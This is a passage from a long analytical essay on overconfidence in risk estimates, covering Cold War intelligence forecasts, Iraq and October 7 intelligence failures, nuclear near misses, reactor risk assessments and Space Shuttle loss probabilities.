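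Budgets may also have played a part. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force because it owned the American bombers and most of the missiles, gave the highest forecasts for 1963 each time. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Gordin noticed a similar pattern in the late 1940s forecasts, when the Air Force expected a Soviet atomic bomb soon and the Navy expected it later. This doesn't prove that anyone skewed a forecast on purpose. The Army's intelligence chief had a good argument for his lower figure. He said the failed searches for launch sites were evidence, and that dismissing them led to "unrealistic over-estimation". And the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, also made forecasts that were far too high.

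The agencies also underestimated some Soviet weapons. In February 1960 they forecast that by mid-1961 the Soviets would have 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. In September 1961 they estimated that there were 250 to 300, close to their forecast. But they had expected the number to stay at 250 until 1964, and by October 1963 they had found about 675 launch positions, some of them for a longer-range missile that the first forecast had not covered. The same analysts had predicted far too many missiles of another kind in the same 1960 document. In 1963 they admitted that they still had "difficulty in understanding the Soviet rationale" for aiming so much at Europe.

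### Iraq's weapons in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the March 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

An earlier underestimate contributed to this error. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American agencies had believed, and the agencies did not want to make the same mistake again. Iraq's secrecy also contributed, because the country had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not prove that they were gone. Analysts who expected the worst took the missing records as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

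The analysts also focused too narrowly on the chance that Iraq was building a nuclear bomb, which Friedman suggests in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* is partly why they misread its aluminium tubes. If they had split 100% probability between centrifuges, rockets and any other use, they would have had to ask how well the evidence fitted each. The claim about the tubes was plausible, but the analysts were too certain of it. Friedman understands threat inflation in general as this kind of overconfidence.

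### Israel and Gaza before October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. About 5,000 fighters and civilians crossed the border, where Israel had fewer than 700 soldiers, according to All Israel News. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

The border barrier of fences, walls and sensors cost $1.1 billion (The Christian Science Monitor, *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*). After the attack, the army acknowledged that its engineers had designed the barrier to control protests and stop small groups, not a large surprise assault (Jewish Insider, *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy*, 2025). The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found that Israel had overestimated the barrier's strength (Michigan Public, 2025).

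The Israeli army had stationed fewer troops on the border because of its misplaced confidence in the barrier, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. A later inquiry into one outpost, covered in Ynet's *IDF probe*, found that the soldiers there had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence. Eighteen soldiers and commanders died in the fighting in that area. The troop numbers and the training are good evidence of what the army expected, because commanders decided both before the attack.

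Israel also misjudged what Hamas wanted. The army told the American broadcaster NPR that it had assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war" and cared more about governing Gaza (Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025)). Hamas encouraged this belief by deception. But in 2022 Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass invasion, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", and had dismissed it as unrealistic, according to the news agency JNS. A warrant officer in the army's signals intelligence unit had also warned that Hamas was ready for a large surprise assault (JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026)).

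Secrecy explains less of Israel's failure before the October 7 attack than it does of the Soviet cases. Lappin reports that a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. In November 2025 the panel concluded that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack (TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*). The army's own investigators found that in all those years nobody had seriously tried to ask "Where are we wrong?", according to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*.

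The army was investigating itself, however, and The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7* notes that Israel still had no independent state inquiry three years after the attack. The investigators also knew which warning had come true. Judging how unreasonable it was to dismiss Jericho Wall would require knowing how many other enemy plans Israeli analysts had read and rightly dismissed, and the published findings omit that number.

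### A test of 1,894 officials

Every case so far is well known because something went wrong, or because people feared it would. Friedman's study avoids this problem because he chose the questions before he knew how well anyone would answer them.

Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges in the United States, Canada, Norway and Italy. They came from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, and about three-quarters were serving officers. For each of 30 to 40 statements, officials estimated the chance that it was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together the officials made 63,130 judgments.

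Their 90% judgments were right only 57% of the time. Statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better, on average, by answering 50% to everything. They gave higher odds to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment less certain.

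The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman asked some of them, for example, for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100% or slightly less. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110% on average, and 244 pairs exceeded 100%. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, and suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false.

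A short warning made officials' estimates slightly more accurate. Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials about a page on how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took about two minutes to read. Their scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the warning (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The warned officials still did worse than someone who always said 50%. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so he could not tell how long the effect lasted.

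Few of the questions resembled the forecasts that had gone wrong in 1949 or 1960. Most were about present facts, and officials answered quickly and alone, whereas agencies argue over real intelligence estimates for weeks. The 2,546 forecasts in the study showed even more overconfidence, but those questions may have been harder. Studies of real intelligence work have found overconfidence less consistently. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Miller found that American estimates of which countries would build nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved.

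The study also does not measure whether officials overrate or underrate their rivals, since an official can be overconfident either that an enemy can attack or that it cannot. The bias towards false positives can lead to either error, depending on how the question is worded. By Friedman's account, an official asked whether Iraq is building a bomb will tend to put the chance too high. But an official asked whether the Gaza barrier will hold should also put the chance too high, and so underestimate Hamas.

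### Underestimation or too much certainty

The historical cases do not support a general bias towards underestimating rivals. American and Israeli officials underestimated Japanese engineers, Soviet bomb-makers and Hamas. But American officials overestimated Soviet ICBMs and Iraqi weapons, and they were right about Japanese industry. Counting famous cases like these would not show whether such a bias exists.

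Governments may underestimate a rival's ability to do something new and overestimate how many familiar weapons it has, but this pattern is at best a guess. The Zero, the Soviet bomb and the attack from Gaza fit the first part, and the ICBM estimates fit the second. However, American analysts also predicted too few medium-range missiles, which contradicts the second part.

Overconfidence fits the failures better. Analysts in 1947 set an "absolute lower limit" by assuming that the Soviets would work at the American pace, and analysts in 1960 gave a range of 140 to 200 for a number that turned out to be four. In each case officials had little direct evidence, or distrusted what they had, so they relied on an assumption, which determined whether they guessed too high or too low. Contempt and old information led to low guesses, while worst-case planning and a recent unpleasant surprise led to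 high ones. Friedman's survey found that such overconfidence is common among officials who answer quickly, though the Canadian forecasts suggest that careful analysts can avoid it.

An official who reacted to the surprise Soviet atomic test of 1949 by raising every estimate of Soviet strength would have overestimated Soviet ICBMs in 1960 by even more than US intelligence did. Giving a wider range would have helped both times.

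## The belief that nuclear weapons are under control, from 1954

The physicists responsible for the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 allowed for a much bigger explosion than they expected, but the radioactive ash still hurt people because the organisers had poorly forecast where it would fall.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and remains the largest American nuclear explosion. Its designers had expected less than half that force. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the dangers of physics experiments, gives their estimate as five megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as six or seven.

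The designers had misjudged the fuel. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, it was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen), in which 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was the slightly heavier lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium, which releases a great deal of energy and another neutron. The designers counted on the lithium-6 to do this and left the lithium-7 out of their calculation. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and frees a neutron as well, so most of the lithium they had treated as ballast became fuel. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* calls this a "tritium bonus". (*The Black Hole Case*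 describes another reaction, in which lithium-7 loses a neutron and turns into lithium-6. That would also have added fuel.)

Radioactive ash reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) records that the United States evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of its own military personnel, and that it took two days to remove the people of Rongelap and Utirik. The ash also contaminated the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the zone the US Navy had closed to shipping. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have worsened.

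Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in the official history, *Castle Bravo*, that the surprising yield was not the main reason about 665 islanders received too much radiation, although popular accounts attribute this to the lithium. The test's scientific staff had asked the designers to calculate a maximum yield as well as a probable one, and the designers sent both by radiotelegram on 18 February. The maximum was high enough to include 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, privately assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft had to stay, and this may have saved their crews.

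The fallout forecast was much worse. Before each test, the organisers used the winds to mark out a 500-mile-long sector where dangerous fallout might land, and they did not allow it to include inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet think the fallout would have hit Rongelap and Rongerik even at the yield the designers expected, because a smaller bomb would still have made an enormous cloud. A seven-megaton test the following month produced a cloud that rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes.

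Kunkle worked for the laboratory that designed the bomb and Ristvet for a Pentagon agency, so they had some reason to judge the designers kindly. But the telegram, which was written before the test, supports their account. The scientists knew that their best guess of the yield might be poor, as it was, but they wrongly believed they could keep the fallout away from people.

### What leaders did not know or command in 1962

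In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, settled the crisis within two weeks, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Historians later found that both men had been unaware of some of the most dangerous facts.

Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured bombing the missile sites and then invading Cuba. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out that the Soviets already had short-range nuclear weapons on the island to repel an invasion. Those who wanted to invade did not know this and gave little thought to the possibility. The Americans found out only in 1992, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, then said that the Soviets would "almost surely" have used nuclear weapons against an invading force.

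McNamara may have overstated this, because Moscow had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission. Nobody can know whether he would have obeyed while American troops were overrunning his positions. But there is good evidence of what American officials expected. Kennedy's staff drafted a speech announcing that air strikes had taken place and hinting at an invasion. In mid-November, more than two weeks after Khrushchev had given way, the heads of the armed services assured Kennedy that their forces were in an "optimum posture" to invade.

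During the week he kept the crisis secret, Kennedy changed his mind and chose a naval blockade. His military advisers kept pressing for a full invasion, according to Chatham House, a London research institute.

During the blockade, American destroyer crews dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to signal it to surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare to launch the torpedo. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree to a launch, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and await orders from Moscow.

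The story became public only in 2002, and the versions differ. According to the magazine Nautilus, Arkhipov refused to fire when both of the other officers wanted to. Hellman says there were two officers, one of whom wanted to use the weapon, and suggests that the chance of a launch was about 25%. He admits that nobody can give a precise figure, and recollections that surfaced forty years later are not enough evidence for one.

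Khrushchev did not have full command of his forces in Cuba either. On 27 October a Soviet air-defence unit shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island and killed the pilot. Local commanders had decided to fire without asking him.

### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Kalanyos's *What Luck Has to Do With It* uses the incident as one of its main examples of luck in nuclear history.

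Before anyone could order a launch, the duty officer at the satellite control centre had to judge whether a warning was real and report to his superiors, who then had to inform the general staff and the political leadership. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer that night, stopped this process by reporting a malfunction. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glare of rocket engines.

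When Petrov reported a false alarm, he had no proof that it was one, and many years later he put the odds at about fifty-fifty. Those weren't necessarily the odds of nuclear war that night, because if he had passed the warning on, his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation or doubted that a real attack would be so small.

### Do organisations learn from near misses?

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, compared two theories of dangerous organisations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The more hopeful theory holds that an organisation can handle a dangerous technology with very few serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, install backups, train staff to act well without waiting for orders, and learn from mistakes. The other theory, which Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen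 eventually in systems whose parts affect one another quickly and in unexpected ways. Backups make such systems more complicated, and people who fear blame hide what went wrong, so their colleagues cannot learn from it.

Sagan expected American nuclear forces to fit the hopeful theory, because they had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. After going through their records, he judged that the pessimistic theory fitted better. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. The alarm was a safety device, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired it wrongly, so it signalled pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

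The United States learned from Castle Bravo but also hid what had happened. According to the National Security Archive, the navy enlarged the closed zone from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles after the accident. But Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that a shift in the wind had carried the fallout to the islands, and later wrote that the islanders had left "immediately". The test organisers told the commission within weeks that the winds had been close to the forecast, and Kunkle and Ristvet find that any shift made no significant difference. An official who believed Strauss would have tried to improve the weather forecasts, although the larger error was in predicting where such a cloud would drop its ash.

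Petrov's superiors also had something to hide, because his report implied that their new warning system did not work. By his own account they reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook, and the public did not hear of the incident until the 1990s.

### Pelopidas on luck

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, thinks people draw the wrong lesson even from the nuclear crises they know about. Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that nobody can fully predict or control such a crisis, and that overconfidence about this is dangerous. Luck, in this debate, means that the weapons stayed unused for reasons that nobody in charge had planned or could have relied on. People who credit good management for an outcome that partly depended on luck will expect to manage the next crisis too.

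Pelopidas traces overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons to three failures to learn from past crises, and he finds some of its sources particularly acute in France. He disputes the assumption that the existence of nuclear weapons is enough to frighten leaders into being careful. Much of the faith in deterrence depends on this assumption, since a leader who feels no fear has less reason to hold back. Pelopidas uses unpublished French documents to show how France experienced the Cuban missile crisis and how its interpretation changed afterwards. He also criticizes scholars for often extrapolating from theory when they should have looked at what people did. The last senior participants in the crisis have now died, so fewer people can contradict a simplified account of it.

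The argument that luck averted disaster is hard to test, because almost any crisis includes some detail that might have gone differently, and nobody recorded the odds beforehand. It is most convincing where documents show that leaders were mistaken about something important and avoided disaster for another reason. Kennedy's advisers had not allowed for the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, and US troops avoided them because Kennedy had rejected an invasion for other reasons.

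Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy, said that "plain dumb luck" had brought everyone through, as Nautilus recalls.

### The psychology of leaders

If fear does not reliably restrain leaders, more depends on their judgement. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, worries most about regimes in which one person holds power with few checks, as in many of the newer nuclear states. She describes four errors to which such leaders are especially exposed:

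- They are more certain than they are accurate, and advisers chosen for loyalty do not correct them.
- They expect their plans to take less time and cost less than similar plans have done, as Vladimir Putin did when he expected to win in Ukraine in days.
- They trust a prediction because the story behind it hangs together. In a study by Scott Plous, people thought a nuclear war following a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible.
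- They rank their own country's safety above everything else, and can therefore justify almost any amount of harm to others.

McDermott cites an experiment in which people playing a war game were more likely to attack if they were overconfident, especially if they were men. She recommends that leaders explicitly consider why they might be wrong, and that governments prepare a list of questions for leaders to answer before they can authorise a nuclear launch. She concedes that the leaders who most need such procedures are the least likely to adopt them. Even elected leaders can get round them. In 1980, President Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, and Carter held the decisive meetings while Vance was away.

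Most of this evidence comes from experiments on ordinary people or from decisions already known to have turned out badly, so it does not show that autocrats have handled nuclear weapons worse than other leaders. In 1962 Kennedy's military advisers, part of the institutions that are supposed to restrain a president, wanted to invade Cuba, and Kennedy held them back.

### The case that the danger is exaggerated

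Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Gavin (2020) thinks that American talk of nuclear danger has been out of proportion to this record. Eight more states have built the bomb since then, and nuclear powers have gone through wars, crises and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Gavin suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was in 1962. Fear of nuclear weapons has also done harm, since it helped lead the United States into war in Iraq.

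Deterrence theory offers an explanation for the long peace. Gavin writes that Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and others hold that very few political aims are worth a nuclear war, and that states will therefore push their claims only so far and then back down. On this view, Kennedy and Khrushchev acted rationally in frightening each other and then looking for a way out.

The safeguards also worked. The Soviet navy required several officers to agree before a submarine fired a nuclear torpedo, and on B-59 one of them refused. The Soviet warning system relied on a person to check the satellite's report, and he caught the error. An officer at Volk Field stopped the aircraft on the runway. These outcomes were not all luck, because people and procedures did what they were there to do. Over eight decades soldiers have guarded and moved tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and dropped or lost some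 of them, without causing an accidental nuclear explosion.

Pessimists have made poor predictions too. Scouras notes that in the early 1960s, Kennedy and others expected far more countries to have nuclear weapons than now do.

Gavin allows, however, that the costly policies he criticises may have prevented a catastrophe, and he does not claim to know that the world is safe. He thinks nobody really knows why there has been no thermonuclear war. He is as impatient with scholars who told him they fully understand deterrence as with those who expect disaster.

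### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through one year without an attack is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n years without an attack would have been only 5% likely. Statisticians reject any higher value because it would make that record even less likely.

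If (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, then n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The 81 years from 1945 to 2026 give an upper bound of 3/81, or roughly 3.7% a year. If the count starts in 1955, which Hellman takes as the start of nuclear deterrence, the bound is 3/71, or about 4.2%.

This rules out little besides very high risks. The table shows how likely the record would be at several rates, and what each rate would mean for a child who lives to 85.

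| Yearly chance of nuclear attack | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 99% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 44% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 million | almost 100% | less than 1 in a million |

Eight decades without a nuclear war would be about as likely as a coin landing heads if the risk were 1% a year, and about twice as likely if it were 0.1%. So someone who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about two to one. That is modest evidence, and it leaves open whether a child born today will probably see a nuclear war.

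The calculation also treats the risk as constant, although it changes over time. Hellman guesses that the worst month of the Cuban crisis accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years to 2021. The long record is evidence about the average risk, but weak evidence about the risk in a year when two nuclear powers are close to war.

### How to read a near miss

The absence of nuclear war proves little about whether the weapons are under control, so researchers look at the occasions when war came close. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means peace. The coin has always come up tails, but sometimes it teetered on its edge first, and he argues that those years were more dangerous than the years when it fell flat.

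His best example is the supersonic airliner Concorde. It had no fatal crashes before July 2000, so it looked like the safest airliner in the world. That month a burst tyre punctured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had already been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than one failure in ten had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who examined those incidents could have seen the danger before the crash.

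The same incidents could have reassured an airline, which might have reasoned that many tyres had burst and every aircraft had landed safely. Counting near misses cannot settle whether they are reassuring or alarming. Suppose there had been 30 nuclear near misses in 81 years and no war. By the 3/n rule, the chance that a near miss leads to war is at most about 3/30, or 10%. Near misses would have happened at a rate of 30/81, or 0.37 a year, and 10% of 0.37 is 3.7% a year, the same bound as before. With 60 near misses, the upper bound for each would halve but they would be twice as common, so the yearly bound would not change.

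A near miss is reassuring if a safeguard stopped it as designed and others were in place behind it, but alarming if the outcome depended on one person's choice or an accident of timing, with no other safeguard in place. Petrov's false alarm has elements of both. His job was to check the satellite warning, and his superiors might also have caught the error, but he had little information to go on. The B-59 incident looks worse. The rule requiring several officers to agree did work, but by one account only one officer refused, and the submarine was out of contact with Moscow.

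To estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war, researchers have to judge how close each incident came to causing one. Kennedy later put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. He could not check this estimate, and he did not know about the battlefield weapons or the torpedo, both of which would have given him reason to raise it. If his estimate was right, that crisis alone adds between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points to the average yearly risk since 1945. Hellman, who also considers many smaller incidents, estimates the total at around 1% a year and claims only that this is the right order of magnitude.

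## Calculated risk and actual accidents in reactors and spacecraft, 1975 to 2011

In the 1970s, engineers began using tests of individual reactor parts, such as pumps and valves, to calculate the chance of accidents that had never happened. They published the results, so readers can compare the calculated odds with the accidents that followed.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of parts with the sequences of failures that lead to it. The first full example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on the three-year study. American reactors of the kind they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one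 year) and had never melted their fuel, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting past accidents.

Earlier figures were little more than guesses. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the government polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. Officials admitted at the time that nobody knew, or would ever know, the exact figure.

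A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its radioactive fuel keeps giving off heat. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to replace it, or the core, which holds the fuel, will melt. Analysts lay out the possibilities in an event tree, which starts with one failure and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works.

Suppose that a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the rate Rasmussen's team used for one size of break. Suppose also that the reactor has two emergency pumps, that either can keep the core cool, and that each fails one time in 100 when needed. (The pump figures are invented.) The tree then has three branches.

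| Pipe | First pump | Second pump | Core | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Works | Not needed | Safe | 1 in 1,010 |
| Breaks | Fails | Works | Safe | 1 in 101,000 |
| Breaks | Fails | Fails | Melts | 1 in 10 million |

The chance of each branch is the product of the probabilities along it, so the last line is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100. The analysts repeat this for every other failure that could start an accident, then add up the chances of all the branches that end in a melted core.

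To calculate how often a pump fails, engineers use a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes, such as a burnt-out motor, a closed valve or a mechanic's mistake. They have records of how often each cause occurs, even if the whole system has never failed.

Rasmussen's team traced thousands of paths in this way and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. They knew that earlier uses of the method had produced failure rates "so small as to contradict common experience". They conceded that they could not prove they had covered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

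### When backups fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the failures are independent. Suppose one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables all the pumps at once, such as a fire or a flood. Each pump still fails once in 100 times, but a meltdown is now much more likely.

| Number of pumps | Chance of a melt per year if failures are independent | Chance if one in ten disables every pump |
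|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 925,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

An analyst who assumes that three pumps fail independently will calculate a risk a thousand times too low. Adding the third pump makes the calculated risk a hundred times smaller but reduces the true risk by less than 10 percent.

Seven months before Rasmussen's team published their final report, a fire showed how this could happen. On 22 March 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart, so the fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven valves they used to keep the pressure down. Only one small pump, meant for another purpose, could still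 add water, but the operators repaired the valves in time.

Rasmussen's team calculated afterwards that such a fire had a one in 300 chance of melting the core. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, objected that the team had treated the failure of the last four valves as random, although those valves shared an air supply that ran out because the operators had used them so often. The reviewers wrote that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

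The team had considered some shared causes. They noticed, for example, that two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of weaker pipes, and that nobody would know if the first had stuck open until the second failed. They calculated that testing the valves separately every month would make a double failure about 20 times less likely. But they expected earthquakes, floods and tidal waves to add little to the total risk.

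Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes mattered as little as Rasmussen's team had claimed, and they included tsunamis in their list of shared causes to guard against. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising, which saved Browns Ferry, and this omission would have made the figure too high. The reviewers were sure only that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimate.

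Other experts were more confident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the figure could be too low by a factor of less than four but was most likely 12 times too high. Two years after an American reactor melted, *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology* named after the study's code number, used the operating record to argue that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

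### Core melts up to 2011

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was closed. They misread another instrument as showing too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

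On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, disabled safety systems to run a test. The reactor's design made it unstable at low power, and a surge destroyed it.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Its emergency generators started, but a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of them, and three reactors melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had protected it against a wave of less than six metres. In 2008 the company's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, and its managers had asked for more research.

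By then, reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts is 14,500/20,000, or 0.725. If melts happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of exactly k melts follows the Poisson formula, e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!, where λ is the expected number. With λ at 0.725, the chance is 48% for no core melts, 35% for one and 13% for two.

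| Fukushima counted as | Core melts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three events | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.09% |
| One event | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 3.7% |

The first line makes the study look worse than it should, because the formula assumes that core melts are independent, and one wave caused all three at Fukushima. Counting them separately repeats the mistake about the pumps. Counting Fukushima once is a fairer test, and it suggests that the estimate was about four times too low for the world's reactors.

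However, Rasmussen's team modelled only particular American designs cooled by ordinary water, and Chernobyl's design was very different. American reactors had run for about 3,600 reactor-years by 2011 and had one core melt. At the team's estimated rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 16%, so the American record does not show that the team was wrong.

The average also hides changes over time, because regulators altered reactors after each accident. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) note in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, and conclude that the true risk in 1975 was between four and ten times the estimate. Their range has the same weakness as the world total because it includes Chernobyl.

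Benjamin and colleagues point out that Rasmussen's team had not allowed for control-room instruments as misleading as those at Three Mile Island, and that no risk assessment at the time covered operators who actively did the wrong thing, as at Chernobyl. Of the three accidents, they attribute only Fukushima to a kind of failure that analysts already knew how to model.

Critics found similar omissions in later reactor assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that analysts assumed ageing did no damage, the steel vessel around the core could not fail, and workers made far fewer mistakes than they actually did. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, reports that almost all researchers who start from the accident record have found the calculated risks far too low. It also cites the chairman of the World Association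 of Nuclear Operators, who called the industry overconfident about risk.

The 1975 study was still useful. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks were a bigger danger than large ones, and a small leak caused the core melt at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators paid too little attention to small leaks and human error. Rasmussen's team also expected a typical core melt to kill nobody nearby, and nobody near Three Mile Island died of acute radiation exposure.

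### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, each with seven people aboard. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought the loss of a Shuttle was. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put it at about one in 100 flights and managers at one in 100,000. He calculated that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

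Two space shuttles were lost in 135 flights. If the risk of losing a shuttle on each flight had been one in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. At a risk of one in 100, it would have been 39%. The record rules out the managers' estimate. Feynman couldn't tell whether they believed it or used it to reassure the politicians who paid for the programme. If they didn't believe it, it is evidence of salesmanship rather than overconfidence.

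The managers' argument for such a low estimate of the risk was circular. NASA wrote in one document that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to one or that it ought to be.

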